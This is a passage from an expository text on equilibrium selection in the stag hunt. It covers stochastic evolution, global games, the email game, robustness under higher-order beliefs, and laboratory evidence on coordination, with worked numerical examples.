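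A cheat could learn the signal and still hunt hare. As long as at least two thirds of those who use the signal hunt stag, cheating brings no advantage, because against an honest partner it earns 3, while hunting stag earns 4. Once cheats make up more than a third, the signal becomes worthless.

Without signals, rare mistakes favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob showed this in 1993, and Peyton Young did the same for a related learning process.

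Suppose ten hunters play g(2) every season. Each does what would have been best against last season's mix of hunters, but has a 1% chance of doing the opposite by mistake. Stag is best if at least seven of the ten hunted stag last season, since the critical probability, 2/3, is between 0.6 and 0.7.

If everyone hunts stag, four mistakes in one season leave six stag hunters, and everyone switches to hare. If everyone hunts hare, it takes seven mistakes in one season to make everyone switch to stag. Four or more mistakes happen about once in 500,000 seasons, and seven or more about once in 860 billion. The population therefore hunts hare almost all the time in the long run. As mistakes become rarer, the share of time spent hunting hare approaches 100%.

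The result concerns the very long run. In a population of thirty, it takes eleven mistakes in one season to end stag hunting, and that many occur less than once in 200 trillion seasons. Over any realistic period, hunters who start with stag will continue with it, so history matters more than risk dominance.

The wait is much shorter if hunters meet only their neighbours, as Glenn Ellison showed in 1993. Suppose the thirty hunters live in a ring and each hunts with one of their two neighbours, chosen at random. A hunter with one neighbour who hunts hare has only a 1/2 chance of being joined in a stag hunt, so the hunter switches to hare. Two neighbouring mistakes are enough to turn the whole ring to hare within fourteen seasons, and such a pair occurs about once in 330 seasons. A group of stag hunters cannot spread this way, because those at its edge have a hare hunter on one side and so switch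 to hare.

### Risk-seeking, small samples and scouting

Three papers from 2026 show how the prediction depends on what the hunters want and what they can see. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the average payoff with a measure that reflects attitudes to risk. They value an uncertain payoff R at

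(1/β) × log E[exp(βR)],

where E is the average. When β is near 0 this is the ordinary average, and when β is positive it gives more weight to high payoffs. The critical probability for Stag in g(2) becomes

(e^(2β) − 1) / (e^(4β) − e^(3β) + e^(2β) − 1).

The probability of Stag above which Stag is the best response is 2/3 at β = 0, falls below 1/2 when β is above about 0.28, and is 0.37 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.5, it takes four mistakes to leave all-Hare in the population of ten and seven to leave all-Stag, the reverse of the earlier count.

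Mohammadi and colleagues prove that, in symmetric games with two actions, raising β moves the long-run outcome towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever that equilibrium differs from the one with the better worst case. They also show that, in games with more actions, sufficiently risk-seeking players select an equilibrium that meets a stronger form of payoff dominance, if such an equilibrium exists and the population is large enough.

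This result is consistent with the one from 1993. Hunters with a positive β choose as if they maximised the average of exp(βR). With β = 0.5, the deviation losses in these transformed payoffs are 2.9 at Stag and 1.7 at Hare, so Stag is risk-dominant. Rare mistakes still select the risk-dominant equilibrium, but risk dominance now depends on the transformed payoffs. Stag becomes risk-dominant only if the hunters have a considerable taste for risk. The threshold is about β = 0.28, where a hunter values an even chance of 4 or 0 at about 2.5 instead of its average of 2.

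*Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) instead assumes that each person observes a small number k of others in a large population, estimates the payoffs from this sample, and chooses by the logit rule, which makes better actions more likely but allows mistakes. If some action is 1/k-dominant in a two-action coordination game, there is only one equilibrium, and it approaches the risk-dominant one as the logit mistakes vanish.

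In g(2), Hare is a best reply if the chance that the partner hunts hare is at least 1/3, so the condition holds for samples of two. A hunter who sees two others then hunts stag only if both of them did. If everyone revises at once, the share of stag hunters is squared each round, so it falls from 90% to 81%, then 66%, then 43%. With samples of four, the condition fails. A hunter then hunts stag if at least three of the four did, and stag hunting sustains itself once more than about 77% of the population hunts stag.

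Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, reaches the opposite conclusion by letting hunters see each other's preparations. Each hunter prepares for stag or hare, gets a noisy report of the other's equipment, and then either goes ahead or asks to start again. Every restart slightly reduces the eventual payoff. The hunt takes place only if both go ahead, so a hunter can prepare for stag and keep restarting until the partner seems to have prepared for stag too.

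Kuhle also assumes that each hunter occasionally prepares for stag by mistake. Then, if reports are precise enough and restarting lowers payoffs by a small enough amount, in every equilibrium both hunters almost always end up hunting stag, even when Hare is risk-dominant.

Kuhle's model requires any hunt to be better than none, so this example adds 1 to every payoff in g(2). If reports are correct 99.9% of the time and each restart reduces the payoff by 0.1%, a hunter should always prepare for stag when the partner is willing to hunt stag in more than 0.8% of rounds. Without scouting, the threshold is 2/3. If each hunter prepares for stag by mistake in 5% of rounds, both hunt stag at least 81% of the time in any equilibrium. With 99% accuracy and a 1% reduction per restart, Kuhle's lower bound no longer guarantees that they ever both hunt stag.

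The result also disappears if either hunter can force the hunt to go ahead at no cost. A hunter who prepared for stag may then have to hunt alone, and all three equilibria of the original game return. Kuhle shows that the players again select Stag if forcing a hunt costs more than the payoff of a lone hare hunter.

### Which assumptions favour each criterion

The case for payoff dominance is stronger if a hunter's choice of Stag is linked to the partner's, either by team reasoning that both hunters know about or by a signal that only other stag hunters use. It is also stronger if the hunter can avoid going after the stag alone, for example by scouting with a right to call off the hunt, which removes most of the risk. A strong taste for risk also favours Stag, but by changing how the hunters value the payoffs.

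Risk dominance fits hunters who must commit without seeing their partner's preparations and who can break promises without penalty. It also fits populations where people copy what worked against a few others or neighbours, and where mistakes are equally likely in both directions. These assumptions seem more realistic for a single meeting between strangers in g(2), so Hare is the better prediction there. For a group that already hunts stag, the better prediction is that it will continue.

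The size of the safe payoff also matters. A hunter who has promised to hunt stag has a critical probability below 1/2 in g(1.6) if breaking the promise would lower their payoff by more than 0.1. In g(2.9), it would have to lower their payoff by more than 1.4.

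## Selecting an equilibrium through small doubts about payoffs

So far, the hunters in g(x) have known their own safe payoff exactly. In a real wood, each would look around, see some hares and estimate x, and the two estimates would be close but not identical. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) showed that small errors like these can leave the hunters with only one reasonable plan, which follows risk dominance. In such a situation, called a global game, chance draws the true payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes the draw with a small private error.

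### Elimination from both ends

In van Damme's worked example, x is uniform between −1 and 4. Each hunter sees a signal equal to x plus an error, and the two errors are independent and uniform over the same small range. If the errors lie between −0.1 and 0.1, a hunter with a signal of 2 knows that x is between 1.9 and 2.1, with an average of 2, and that the other hunter's signal is between 1.8 and 2.2.

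A hunter's average payoff from Hare depends only on the average value of x, which equals the signal. The earlier rule therefore still holds with the signal in place of x, so Stag is a best reply when the chance of being joined is at least a third of the signal.

A hunter with a signal above 3 therefore hunts hare whatever the other does, and a hunter with a signal below 0 hunts stag. A hunter with a signal of 2.9 thinks there is a 12.5% chance that the other's signal is above 3, in which case the other hunts hare. The chance of being joined is at most 87.5%, but hunting stag at this signal requires 96.7%, so this hunter also hunts hare. A hunter with a signal of 0.1 needs only a 3.3% chance of being joined and has at least 12.5%, so this hunter hunts stag.

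The same reasoning now applies to hunters with slightly less extreme signals, and so on:

| Round | Hare is the only choice above | Stag is the only choice below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.86 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 2.74 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 2.64 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 2.55 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Limit | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The bounds meet at 1.5. Suppose instead that the upper bound stopped at some higher number t. A hunter with a signal of exactly t can't tell whether their own error was larger or smaller than the other hunter's, and so thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be above or below t. The chance of being joined is then at most 1/2. Stag's expected payoff is at most 2, while Hare's is t + 1/2 at that chance, which is more than 2. Hare is strictly better, so hunters with signals just below t would choose it too, and the bound would move down again. The same argument from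 below rules out any stopping point under 1.5. Each hunter therefore chooses Stag when their signal is below 1.5 and Hare when it is above.

Risk dominance switches from Stag to Hare at the same value. The 50-50 belief used to test for risk dominance in symmetric games seemed arbitrary when we assumed it, and in Hi-Lo it led to a contradiction. Here the belief follows from the errors in the signals, and only a hunter exactly at the threshold holds it. A hunter with a signal of 1 is certain that the other's signal is below 1.5 and expects the other to hunt stag too.

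The threshold is 1.5 regardless of the size of the errors. The two signals fall on different sides of it in about 1.3% of hunts when the errors are at most 0.1, and in about 0.013% when they are at most 0.001.

The threshold also moves in the expected direction, unlike the probabilities in the mixed equilibrium. If a shared stag were worth 5 instead of 4, a hunter with an even chance of being joined would get 2.5 from Stag, and the threshold would rise to 2.

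But the selected outcome is often poor. Levin (2006), *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty*, stresses this inefficiency in a similar investment game. In the hunt, x is between 1.5 and 3 in 30% of cases. In those cases, two hunters who both knew x could hunt stag together in equilibrium and get 4 each. With the errors, they nearly always hunt hare and get x.

### Why tiny errors matter so much

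A hunter with a signal of 1.6 knows that x is below 1.7, so Hare is not dominant. But the other hunter's signal may be as high as 1.8, and a hunter with that signal must allow for a partner with a signal of 2. Eight such steps lead to a signal above 3, where Hare is dominant. Both hunters know they are in a coordination game, but this is not common knowledge. Carlsson and van Damme say that the extreme signals therefore have a remote influence on what hunters do at every other signal.

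They also admit that this credits the hunters with far more rationality than Rousseau did, since his hunters gave no thought even to the next day. With errors of 0.1, the upper bound takes fourteen rounds after the first to fall from 3 to 2. As with the chain of fear among independent types, the equilibrium is unique however far people reason, but people who stop after two or three rounds have no obvious way of finding it.

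The elimination also requires some signals that make one action dominant. If everyone knows that x is between 0.3 and 2.7, there are no such signals, and always hunting stag and always hunting hare are both equilibria, however small the errors are.

### The theorem for two-by-two games

The result extends beyond the stag hunt. In a two-by-two game, as the errors shrink to zero, repeated elimination of dominated strategies forces the players to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium of the game drawn. The players may be unsure about any or all of the payoffs. Van Damme and Carlsson report that the result does not depend on the distribution of the payoffs or of the errors, as long as each action is dominant in some of the possible games.

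Risk dominance adds up the players' critical probabilities, and the case where these differ shows why. Suppose that the row hunter's safe payoff is x and the column hunter's is x + 1. The column hunter then needs a higher chance of being joined, so the two hunters have different thresholds. A row hunter at the threshold gives some probability to the column hunter's signal being below its threshold, and a column hunter at the threshold gives some probability to the row hunter's signal being below its threshold. These two probabilities sum to 1 when all values of x are equally likely in advance, because only the difference between the two signals then matters. The proof in *Global Games*, a set of lecture slides (Oyama, 2024), uses this fact.

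A hunter whose signal is exactly at the threshold is indifferent, so the chance that hunter sees of being joined equals the hunter's critical probability. The two hunters' chances sum to 1, so their critical probabilities at the thresholds must too. Risk dominance switches from one equilibrium to the other where the critical probabilities sum to 1. In the example they are x/3 and (x + 1)/3, which sum to 1 at x = 1. With errors of at most 0.1, the row hunter's threshold is 1.02 and the column hunter's is 0.98. At those signals the row hunter thinks there is a 34% chance of being joined, and the column hunter thinks there is a 66% chance. As the errors shrink, both thresholds approach 1.

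### Shared and private uncertainty

Doubt also led to a single equilibrium when the hunters' safe payoffs were independent, but a different one. With safe payoffs uniform between −0.6 and 5.4, the cutoff was 0.6, so two hunters who each have a safe payoff of 1 both hunt hare, although Stag would be risk-dominant if each knew the other's payoff.

In 12.5% of all pairs, both hunters want to match and their safe payoffs sum to less than 3, so Stag would be risk-dominant if they knew each other's types. Within this group, both hunt stag in pairs that make up only 1% of all pairs, both hunt hare in another 4.5%, and one hunts stag alone in the remaining 7%. If we leave out hunters for whom Stag is dominant, two hunters both hunt stag only if their pair is in this group.

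If the hunters instead share a single x, drawn from the same range, and each sees it with a tiny error, the threshold is 1.5 and they hunt stag together 35% of the time. With independent payoffs, they do so only 4% of the time.

The two cases differ in what a hunter at the cutoff believes about the other hunter. With independent payoffs, the chance of being joined depends on the whole distribution of payoffs, so the cutoff fell from 1.5 to 0.6 when the range of safe payoffs moved up by 0.9. With shared payoffs, the chance depends only on how the two hunters' errors compare, and it is 1/2 for either range. Shared doubts can leave a single equilibrium however small they are, whereas private doubts must be large, because Harsanyi's small independent disturbances preserve all the regular equilibria.

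Van Damme and Carlsson think the choice between independent and correlated doubts depends on the situation. Baliga and Sjöström consider independent types natural when players are unsure about each other's innate attitude to conflict, and correlated types when they compete for something like an oil field, whose value matters to both. They doubt that vanishing errors are realistic in many conflicts, because each side would then be almost certain of the other's payoffs.

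Small shared doubts about payoffs also select a single equilibrium less reliably in chicken. If the two players are equally hostile, risk dominance favours neither, and Baliga and Sjöström show for uniform distributions that several equilibria remain when the errors are small. But if everyone knows that one player is more hostile, by more than the errors could account for, there is only one equilibrium. In it, the more hostile player gets their way unless the other would fight whatever their opponent did.

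### The email game

Four years before the theorem, Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed how much can depend on a lack of common knowledge. Its example resembles an old puzzle about two generals who must attack together but can communicate only through messengers who may never arrive.

In a version for the hunters, there is a 1% chance that hares are so plentiful that the safe payoff is 4, and otherwise it is 2. Only the row hunter knows which payoff applies. When it is 2, the row hunter's computer automatically sends the column hunter a message, the column hunter's computer confirms it, the row hunter's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each hunter then sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

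If the safe payoff is 4, the row hunter hunts hare. A column hunter who has received no message thinks that either the safe payoff is 4 or the first message got lost. The odds are 0.01 to 0.99 × 0.01, so the chance that the safe payoff is 4 is 0.5025. This hunter also hunts hare.

A row hunter whose first message has gone unanswered knows that the safe payoff is 2, but not whether the message or its confirmation was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, with probability 0.5025, and in that case the column hunter hunts hare. The column hunter therefore hunts stag with probability at most 0.4975. Stag is worth hunting only if that probability is at least 2/3, so the row hunter's only choice is hare. The same calculation applies to a column hunter who has received one message but not a second, and to every later hunter in the chain.

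So the hunters never hunt stag together. When the safe payoff is 2, at least twenty messages arrive 82% of the time. Both hunters then know that it is 2, each knows that the other knows, and so on for about twenty layers, but they still both hunt hare and get 2 each. If somebody announced the safe payoff to both at once, hunting stag together would be an equilibrium that gives them 4 each.

Rubinstein's result does not depend on odd details of the email system. *Faulty Communication* finds that it also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players who meet in public but never all together. The result may also hold if players can decide whether to communicate.

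*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* introduces a mediator who informs both players on equal terms, which changes the outcome. Suppose the mediator sends each hunter one message when the safe payoff is 2, and each message independently has a 1% chance of getting lost. A hunter who gets the message thinks there is a 99% chance that the other has it too. If those who get it hunt stag, a recipient expects 3.96 from Stag and 2.99 from Hare, so this is an equilibrium. The hunters have fewer layers of knowledge than after twenty emails, since neither is sure that the other knows the payoff, but they coordinate because each is nearly sure that the other does.

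### How far a doubt can spread

The two cases suggest measuring how strongly the hunters believe each layer, rather than counting layers. Shin and colleagues measured this with a quantity they called belief potential. An event's belief potential is the largest probability p for which, in every possible situation, one player believes with probability at least p that the other believes with probability at least p, and so on, that the event has happened. In the email game, the event that the row hunter knows the safe payoff is 4 has a belief potential of 0.5025, the probability that every type in the chain gives to facing the type before it.

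Shin and colleagues compared the belief potential with p-dominance, their measure of how sure players must be of each other before an equilibrium is worth playing. If an equilibrium is p-dominant for some p below the belief potential, it is the only equilibrium left. In g(2), all-Hare is p-dominant for p of 1/3 or more. Since 1/3 is below the belief potential of 0.5025, Hare spreads along the whole chain. If the usual safe payoff were 1, all-Hare would be p-dominant only for p of 2/3 or more, and the spread would stop. Hunters who knew the safe payoff was 1 could then hunt stag together. In games without dominant strategies, the comparison still shrinks the set of equilibria.

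Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris asked which equilibria survive every small doubt of this sort. Their 1997 paper *Refinements and Higher Order Beliefs* connects the email game, p-dominance and uncertain payoffs in one framework. They call an equilibrium robust if every incomplete-information game whose payoffs are almost certainly the original ones has an equilibrium in which the players almost certainly act as they do in the original equilibrium. The email game shows that hunting stag together in g(2) is not robust, because the safe payoff is 2 in 99% of cases, yet the players never hunt stag together.

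Kajii and Morris proved in 1997 that an equilibrium is robust if there are probabilities p_i, summing to less than 1, such that each player i's equilibrium action is a best reply whenever i believes with probability at least p_i that the others will play theirs. In a two-by-two game, each p_i can be the critical probability, the lowest at which player i's equilibrium action is a best reply. The critical probabilities for the risk-dominant equilibrium sum to less than 1, so it is robust.

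Suppose that everybody in g(2) plans to hunt hare, except for some types with unusual payoffs, whose probabilities added over both hunters come to 1%. Counting pairs of types shows why this sum matters. An ordinary type gives up Hare only if it assigns a probability above 2/3 to the other hunter having done so. Call a pair of types split if exactly one of them has given up Hare. At the start, split pairs have a total probability of at most 1%.

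When an ordinary type with probability m gives up Hare, its pairs with types that have already done so, which have a total probability of more than 2m/3, stop being split. Its other pairs, with a total probability of less than m/3, become split. The total probability of split pairs therefore falls by more than m/3. Since it cannot fall below zero, the ordinary types that ever give up Hare have a total probability of at most 3%. Both hunters hunt hare in at least 96% of hunts, whatever the types know about each other.

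When the critical probabilities differ, the same count works if split pairs in which only the row hunter has given up the action get a different weight from those in which only the column hunter has. Suitable weights exist exactly when the critical probabilities sum to less than 1. For Stag in g(2) they sum to 4/3, so no such weights exist. A type gives up Stag once the chance that the other has done so is above 1/3, so the number of split pairs need not shrink and the doubt can spread without limit.

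Some games have no robust equilibrium. Levin notes that if a game has exactly one, a global game selects it whatever the distribution of the errors.

### When the analyst's own model is uncertain

Kajii and Morris began with a game whose payoffs everyone knows. In *Incomplete Information Robustness*, Morris and Ui (2026) ask the same question about a model that already contains private information and where the analyst knows the players' beliefs only approximately.

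Morris and Ui open with an example in which two players each choose between two actions without knowing which of two equally likely situations they are in. In one situation each gets 1 if they match, and in the other each gets 1 if they choose differently. Otherwise they get 0. Every pair of plans yields an average of 1/2, so every pair is an equilibrium. Morris and Ui then add a third, very rare situation in which player 1 has a dominant action, and give the players overlapping information like that in the email game. Repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies now leaves one equilibrium. As the third situation becomes rarer, the players almost always match or differ as they should, and each player's average payoff approaches 1.

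Each player still thinks the two ordinary situations are about equally likely, so the players coordinate as if following recommendations from a device that revealed nothing about the situation to either of them. No ordinary equilibrium of the analyst's model produces this kind of coordination, so none is robust. A robust prediction for this game has to allow for such hidden correlation.

If a game with strategic complements also has a potential, a single function that tracks every player's gains from switching, and only one Bayesian equilibrium maximises the potential's average, then that equilibrium is robust. Morris and Ui apply this to a global game with finitely many signals, none of which makes an action dominant. In its robust equilibrium, the players always choose the risk-dominant action. This result helps when the hunters know that x is between 0.3 and 2.7, where elimination cannot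 start. Always hunting stag and always hunting hare are both equilibria of the analyst's model, but an analyst who allows that the model may be slightly wrong has a reason to expect the hunters to switch at 1.5.

### Public information

The hunters in the global game have only private signals of x. If the village also posts a forecast of x, the other equilibria may return, because uniqueness depends on how precise private signals are relative to public ones. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists this among the main criticisms of the approach and gives market prices as an example of such public information.

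Yildiz derives the condition for normally distributed errors. For the hunters, when private errors are small, the errors' standard deviation must be less than about 1.2 times the variance of the forecast. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.2, its variance is 0.04, and the private errors' standard deviation must be below about 0.047.

Suppose the forecast is 1.5 and private errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The private signals are then twice as accurate as the forecast, but there are three equilibria. In one nearly everybody hunts stag, in another nearly everybody hunts hare, and the third has a cutoff of 1.5. If the standard deviation of private errors falls to 0.02, only the equilibrium with the cutoff of 1.5 remains. A better forecast makes uniqueness harder to get. If the forecast's standard deviation is 0.05, the private signals must be about seventeen times as accurate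 as the forecast for the equilibrium to be unique.

A hunter gives the forecast so much weight because it is evidence about the other hunter as well as about hares. Levin makes this point for a related model in which people want their choices to be close both to the truth and to each other's choices. They rely on a public signal more than its accuracy justifies because everyone else sees it too.

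The forecast can affect hunters' choices even when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.1 and private errors have a standard deviation of 0.007. If the forecast is 0.7, hunters who now estimate x at 2.4 or less still go for the stag. A safe payoff that far above the forecast is so unlikely that each hunter thinks the other has probably seen slightly fewer hares. Yildiz shows that varying the forecast can make either equilibrium the one selected at a given x, however small both kinds of error are.

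This conclusion changes if the hunters are also unsure how accurate the forecast is. Yildiz finds that a large enough surprise then makes the hunters stop trusting the forecast, which leaves the risk-dominant action as the only reasonable one. An analyst can rely on the switch at 1.5 when the hunters have little information in common, and has more reason to expect past conventions to persist when they have a lot.

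### More than two actions

With two players and two actions, the distribution of the errors does not affect which equilibrium is selected. In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) studied games with any number of players and actions, where payoffs depend on a single unknown number like x. As the errors vanish, only one plan for each player survives elimination, but which one it is can depend on the shape of the error distribution. Two analysts could then make different predictions just because they disagree about how hunters misjudge the number of hares.

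Oyama reproduces a table by Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann that shows when the distribution of the errors can affect which equilibrium is selected. In symmetric games with strategic complements, it never does if there are two players with up to three actions each, or any number of players with two actions each. It can with two players and four actions each. In asymmetric games, it can as soon as two players have three actions each, or three players have two.

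A single unknown number is itself a strong assumption when there are many actions. Veiel (2025), in *Essays on Information Economics*, lets two players see every payoff in the table with an error. More than one equilibrium can then survive even as the errors vanish. In Veiel's example each player has four actions, a, b, c and d. If the row player starts at b and the column player at a, they can take turns switching, and whoever switches always gains:

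| Who switches | From | To | Change in that player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column player | a | b | from 6 to 7 |
| Row player | b | d | from 7 to 8 |
| Column player | b | c | from 10 to 15 |
| Row player | d | c | from 15 to 16 |
| Column player | c | a | from 7 to 8 |
| Row player | c | b | from 4 to 8 |

Six improvements have brought them back to where they started. Veiel calls this a better response cycle.

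In a two-action stag hunt, letting types switch in turn ends at an equilibrium, but the switching may never end if it goes around a cycle of actions. Veiel proves that, for symmetric errors and a broad class of games with strategic complements, a single equilibrium survives if and only if there is no relevant cycle. A cycle is relevant if it lies within a set of actions that best replies never lead out of, and if players want to choose one of the cycle's actions even when they are not very sure that the other player will.

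Golden (2026), in *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games*, looks for economic conditions that rule out cycles. One is that each player's payoff is the product of two numbers, one depending on their own action and the other on their opponent's. An example is an investment game in which a single market factor scales the return on every level of investment. The opponent's action can then scale all of a player's gains from moving up, or turn them all into losses, but it cannot make a middle action best. Each player therefore wants to go as high or as low as possible. Once both want to move in the same direction, they keep going that way, so they cannot complete a cycle. Together with Veiel's theorem, this implies a single equilibrium for any number of actions.

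Payoffs close to this form have no cycles either, but the condition cannot be relaxed far. Golden constructs a six-move cycle in a game where each player has three actions and payoffs are sums of two such products. Under strategic complements, a cycle needs at least six moves and at least three actions for each player, so no two-action coordination game can have one. The game g(2) therefore has no cycle, even though the hunters' payoffs in it are not simple products.

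### Other small doubts can select other equilibria

In 2007 Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz raised the more basic objection that the analyst of a global game chooses one kind of small doubt, and other kinds can select a different equilibrium. An action is rationalisable if it survives repeated elimination of actions that are never a best reply, as both Stag and Hare do in g(2). Weinstein and Yildiz proved that, for any rationalisable action, a very slight change in a player's beliefs can make it the only rationalisable one, provided that the players can conceive of payoffs that would make each action dominant. The change is slight because the first layers of belief, up to any finite number, stay as close as one likes to what they were.

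An unreliable email system does this for Stag. Let the safe payoff be −1 half the time, which makes Stag dominant, and 2 otherwise. The row hunter's computer sends a message when the safe payoff is 2, as before, but each message now has a 60% chance of getting lost. A column hunter who has received nothing thinks there is a 62.5% chance that the safe payoff is −1, and hunts stag. A row hunter whose first message has gone unanswered thinks there is a 71% chance of facing that column hunter. This is above 2/3, so the row hunter also hunts stag, and every later type does the same for the same reason.

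Two hunters have each seen ten messages arrive, one through the bad system and one through the reliable one. Each knows that the safe payoff is 2, that their partner knows it, and so on for about ten layers. Yet Stag is the only reasonable choice for one of them and Hare for the other. An analyst who knows only finitely many layers of the hunters' beliefs therefore cannot rule out either action.

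Kajii and Morris's theorem is consistent with this because the two results measure a small change differently. Weinstein and Yildiz keep one hunter's beliefs close to the original ones, but such a hunter may be very rare. With the bad system, half of all hunts have a safe payoff of −1, and ten messages arrive in only about one in 10,000 of the hunts where it is 2. Kajii and Morris require the payoffs to be the original ones almost all the time. If the safe payoff were −1 in only 1% of hunts, a column hunter who had received no messages would think there was a less than 2% chance that it was −1, and would have no reason to give up Hare.

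## What people do in laboratory coordination games

In g(2), payoff dominance selects Stag, while risk dominance and the argument from small shared errors both select Hare. Since 1990 economists have tested such predictions by paying people, mostly students, to play coordination games against anonymous partners. Players usually see neutral labels such as A and B on their screens. In this section, Stag means the action that leads to the better equilibrium and Hare means the safer one.

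### Early experiments with known payoffs

In 1990 Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross tested games with two strict equilibria and a third action that no rational player would choose. Subjects usually reached an equilibrium, but not always the better one. Changing the payoffs from the third action could change which one they reached. In 1992 they ran a plain stag hunt. Hunting stag together gave each player 1,000 points, hunting stag alone gave nothing, and Hare gave 800 whatever the other did, so the critical probability for Stag was 0.8. Thirty subjects played 22 rounds with changing partners. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) reports that subjects overwhelmingly chose Hare, as risk dominance predicts.

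Also in 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment with larger groups. Each member chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Each member earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and 70 cents if everyone chooses 1. According to Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002) in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, pairs reached the best equilibrium even in unfavourable conditions, but groups of 14 to 16 never did better than the safest one.

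The critical probability helps to explain the gap. Someone choosing between 7 and 1 gets $1.30 from 7 if everybody else chooses 7, 10 cents from 7 if anybody chooses 1, and 70 cents from 1 for certain. Choosing 7 therefore earns at least as much on average only if the chance that nobody chooses 1 is at least one half. In a pair, the partner has to choose 7 with probability of at least 1/2. In a group of fifteen, each of the other fourteen has to choose 7 with probability of at least about 95%, if they choose independently.

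### Games with the same critical probability

Paul Straub's 1995 experiment gave a reason to doubt that games with the same critical probability produce the same choices. Straub ran five stag hunts with critical probabilities from 1/3 to 4/5. Ten subjects played each game for nine rounds and never met the same partner twice. McDaniel (2011), in *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, reports that the risk-dominant outcome was the most common in three of the five games. In one of the other two, neither equilibrium risk-dominated the other. The remaining game paid each player 80 if both chose Stag and 30 if both chose Hare. If they chose differently, the hare hunter got 70 and the stag hunter got 10. The critical probability in this game is 2/3, the same as in g(2), but nine of the ten subjects chose Stag in the first round and nine did in the eighth.

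Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck tested the question directly in 2001. Their three games all had a critical probability of 0.8, and each paid 45 for Stag together and 0 for Stag alone. What varied was the cost of a wrong choice. The advantage of Stag over Hare was δ × (p − 0.8) points, where p is the chance that the partner chooses Stag, and δ, which they called the optimisation premium, was 15, 25 or 50. Against a partner with an even chance of choosing Stag, choosing it cost 4.5 points in the first game and 15 in the last. In each game, 64 subjects in groups of eight played 75 rounds with random partners. The shares of Stag in this table come from the data that Dal Bó and colleagues collected:

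| δ | Lone Hare | Hare together | Stag, round 1 | Stag, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 12 | 75% | 71% |
| 25 | 40 | 20 | 70% | 55% |
| 50 | 35 | 40 | 53% | 31% |

The first row also includes 64 subjects from a later experiment with the same payoff ratios. More subjects chose the risk-dominant action as δ rose and mistakes lost them more points. But as δ rose, the gain from hunting stag together instead of hare also fell from 33 points to 5, and the two possible payoffs from Hare came closer together. McDaniel reports that Dimitri Dubois and colleagues later varied δ separately from how much Hare's payoffs varied relative to Stag's. Subjects chose Hare more often when its relative variation was lower and δ was fixed, but raising δ made no difference when the relative variation was fixed.

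### How well the critical probability predicts play

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight experiments with 970 subjects, including ones by Straub and by Battalio's group. In the two games where Stag was risk-dominant, at least 96% of subjects chose it by the eighth round. Where Hare was risk-dominant, the share choosing Stag ranged from 0% to 100% across sessions. After controlling for which action was risk-dominant, Dal Bó and colleagues found that Stag's critical probability had no reliable effect on first-round choices, but by the eighth round subjects chose Stag clearly more often when its critical probability was lower.

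Most of the pooled games had critical probabilities between 2/3 and 4/5, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran an experiment with a wider range. Seventy subjects played sixteen stag hunts side by side in each of fifteen rounds, with a new partner every round. Stag together always paid 90 and Hare together 60. Seven of the games show the pattern:

| Lone Hare | Lone Stag | Critical probability | Stag, round 1 | Stag, round 15 |
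|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.43 | 63% | 57% |
| 65 | 40 | 0.44 | 73% | 84% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 10 | 0.67 | 44% | 10% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

In the first round, the share of subjects choosing Stag ranged from 39% to 84% across games, and the range widened with experience. By the last round, most subjects chose the risk-dominant action in fourteen of the sixteen games. In one of the other two the split was even, and in the other only 40% chose Stag, although it was risk-dominant. Risk dominance predicted the majority's final choice well in these games but was much less reliable for a single group. With payoffs of 25 for a lone hare hunter and 10 for a lone stag hunter, one session ended with more than 90% choosing Stag and another with less than 20%.

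Far more subjects kept choosing Stag in the game with a critical probability of 0.80 than in the one with 0.67. A wrong choice reduces a subject's payoff less in the 0.80 game, where δ is 25 instead of 75, so subjects had less reason to abandon Stag. This fits the result of Battalio's group, although the payoff to a lone stag hunter was also higher in that game.

Playing many games at once seems to have lowered the share of Stag. When other subjects played one of the sixteen games alone, with payoffs of 65 and 20 and a critical probability of 0.62, Stag became more common with experience and reached high levels. In the sixteen-game version, its share fell from 47% to 20%. To check whether complexity was the reason, Dal Bó and colleagues gave subjects a single game with five actions, but they behaved much like subjects who had two. In a 2000 experiment by Frederick Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio,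 however, subjects played 75 stag hunts one after another with changing payoffs, and by McDaniel's account their play came to favour payoff dominance.

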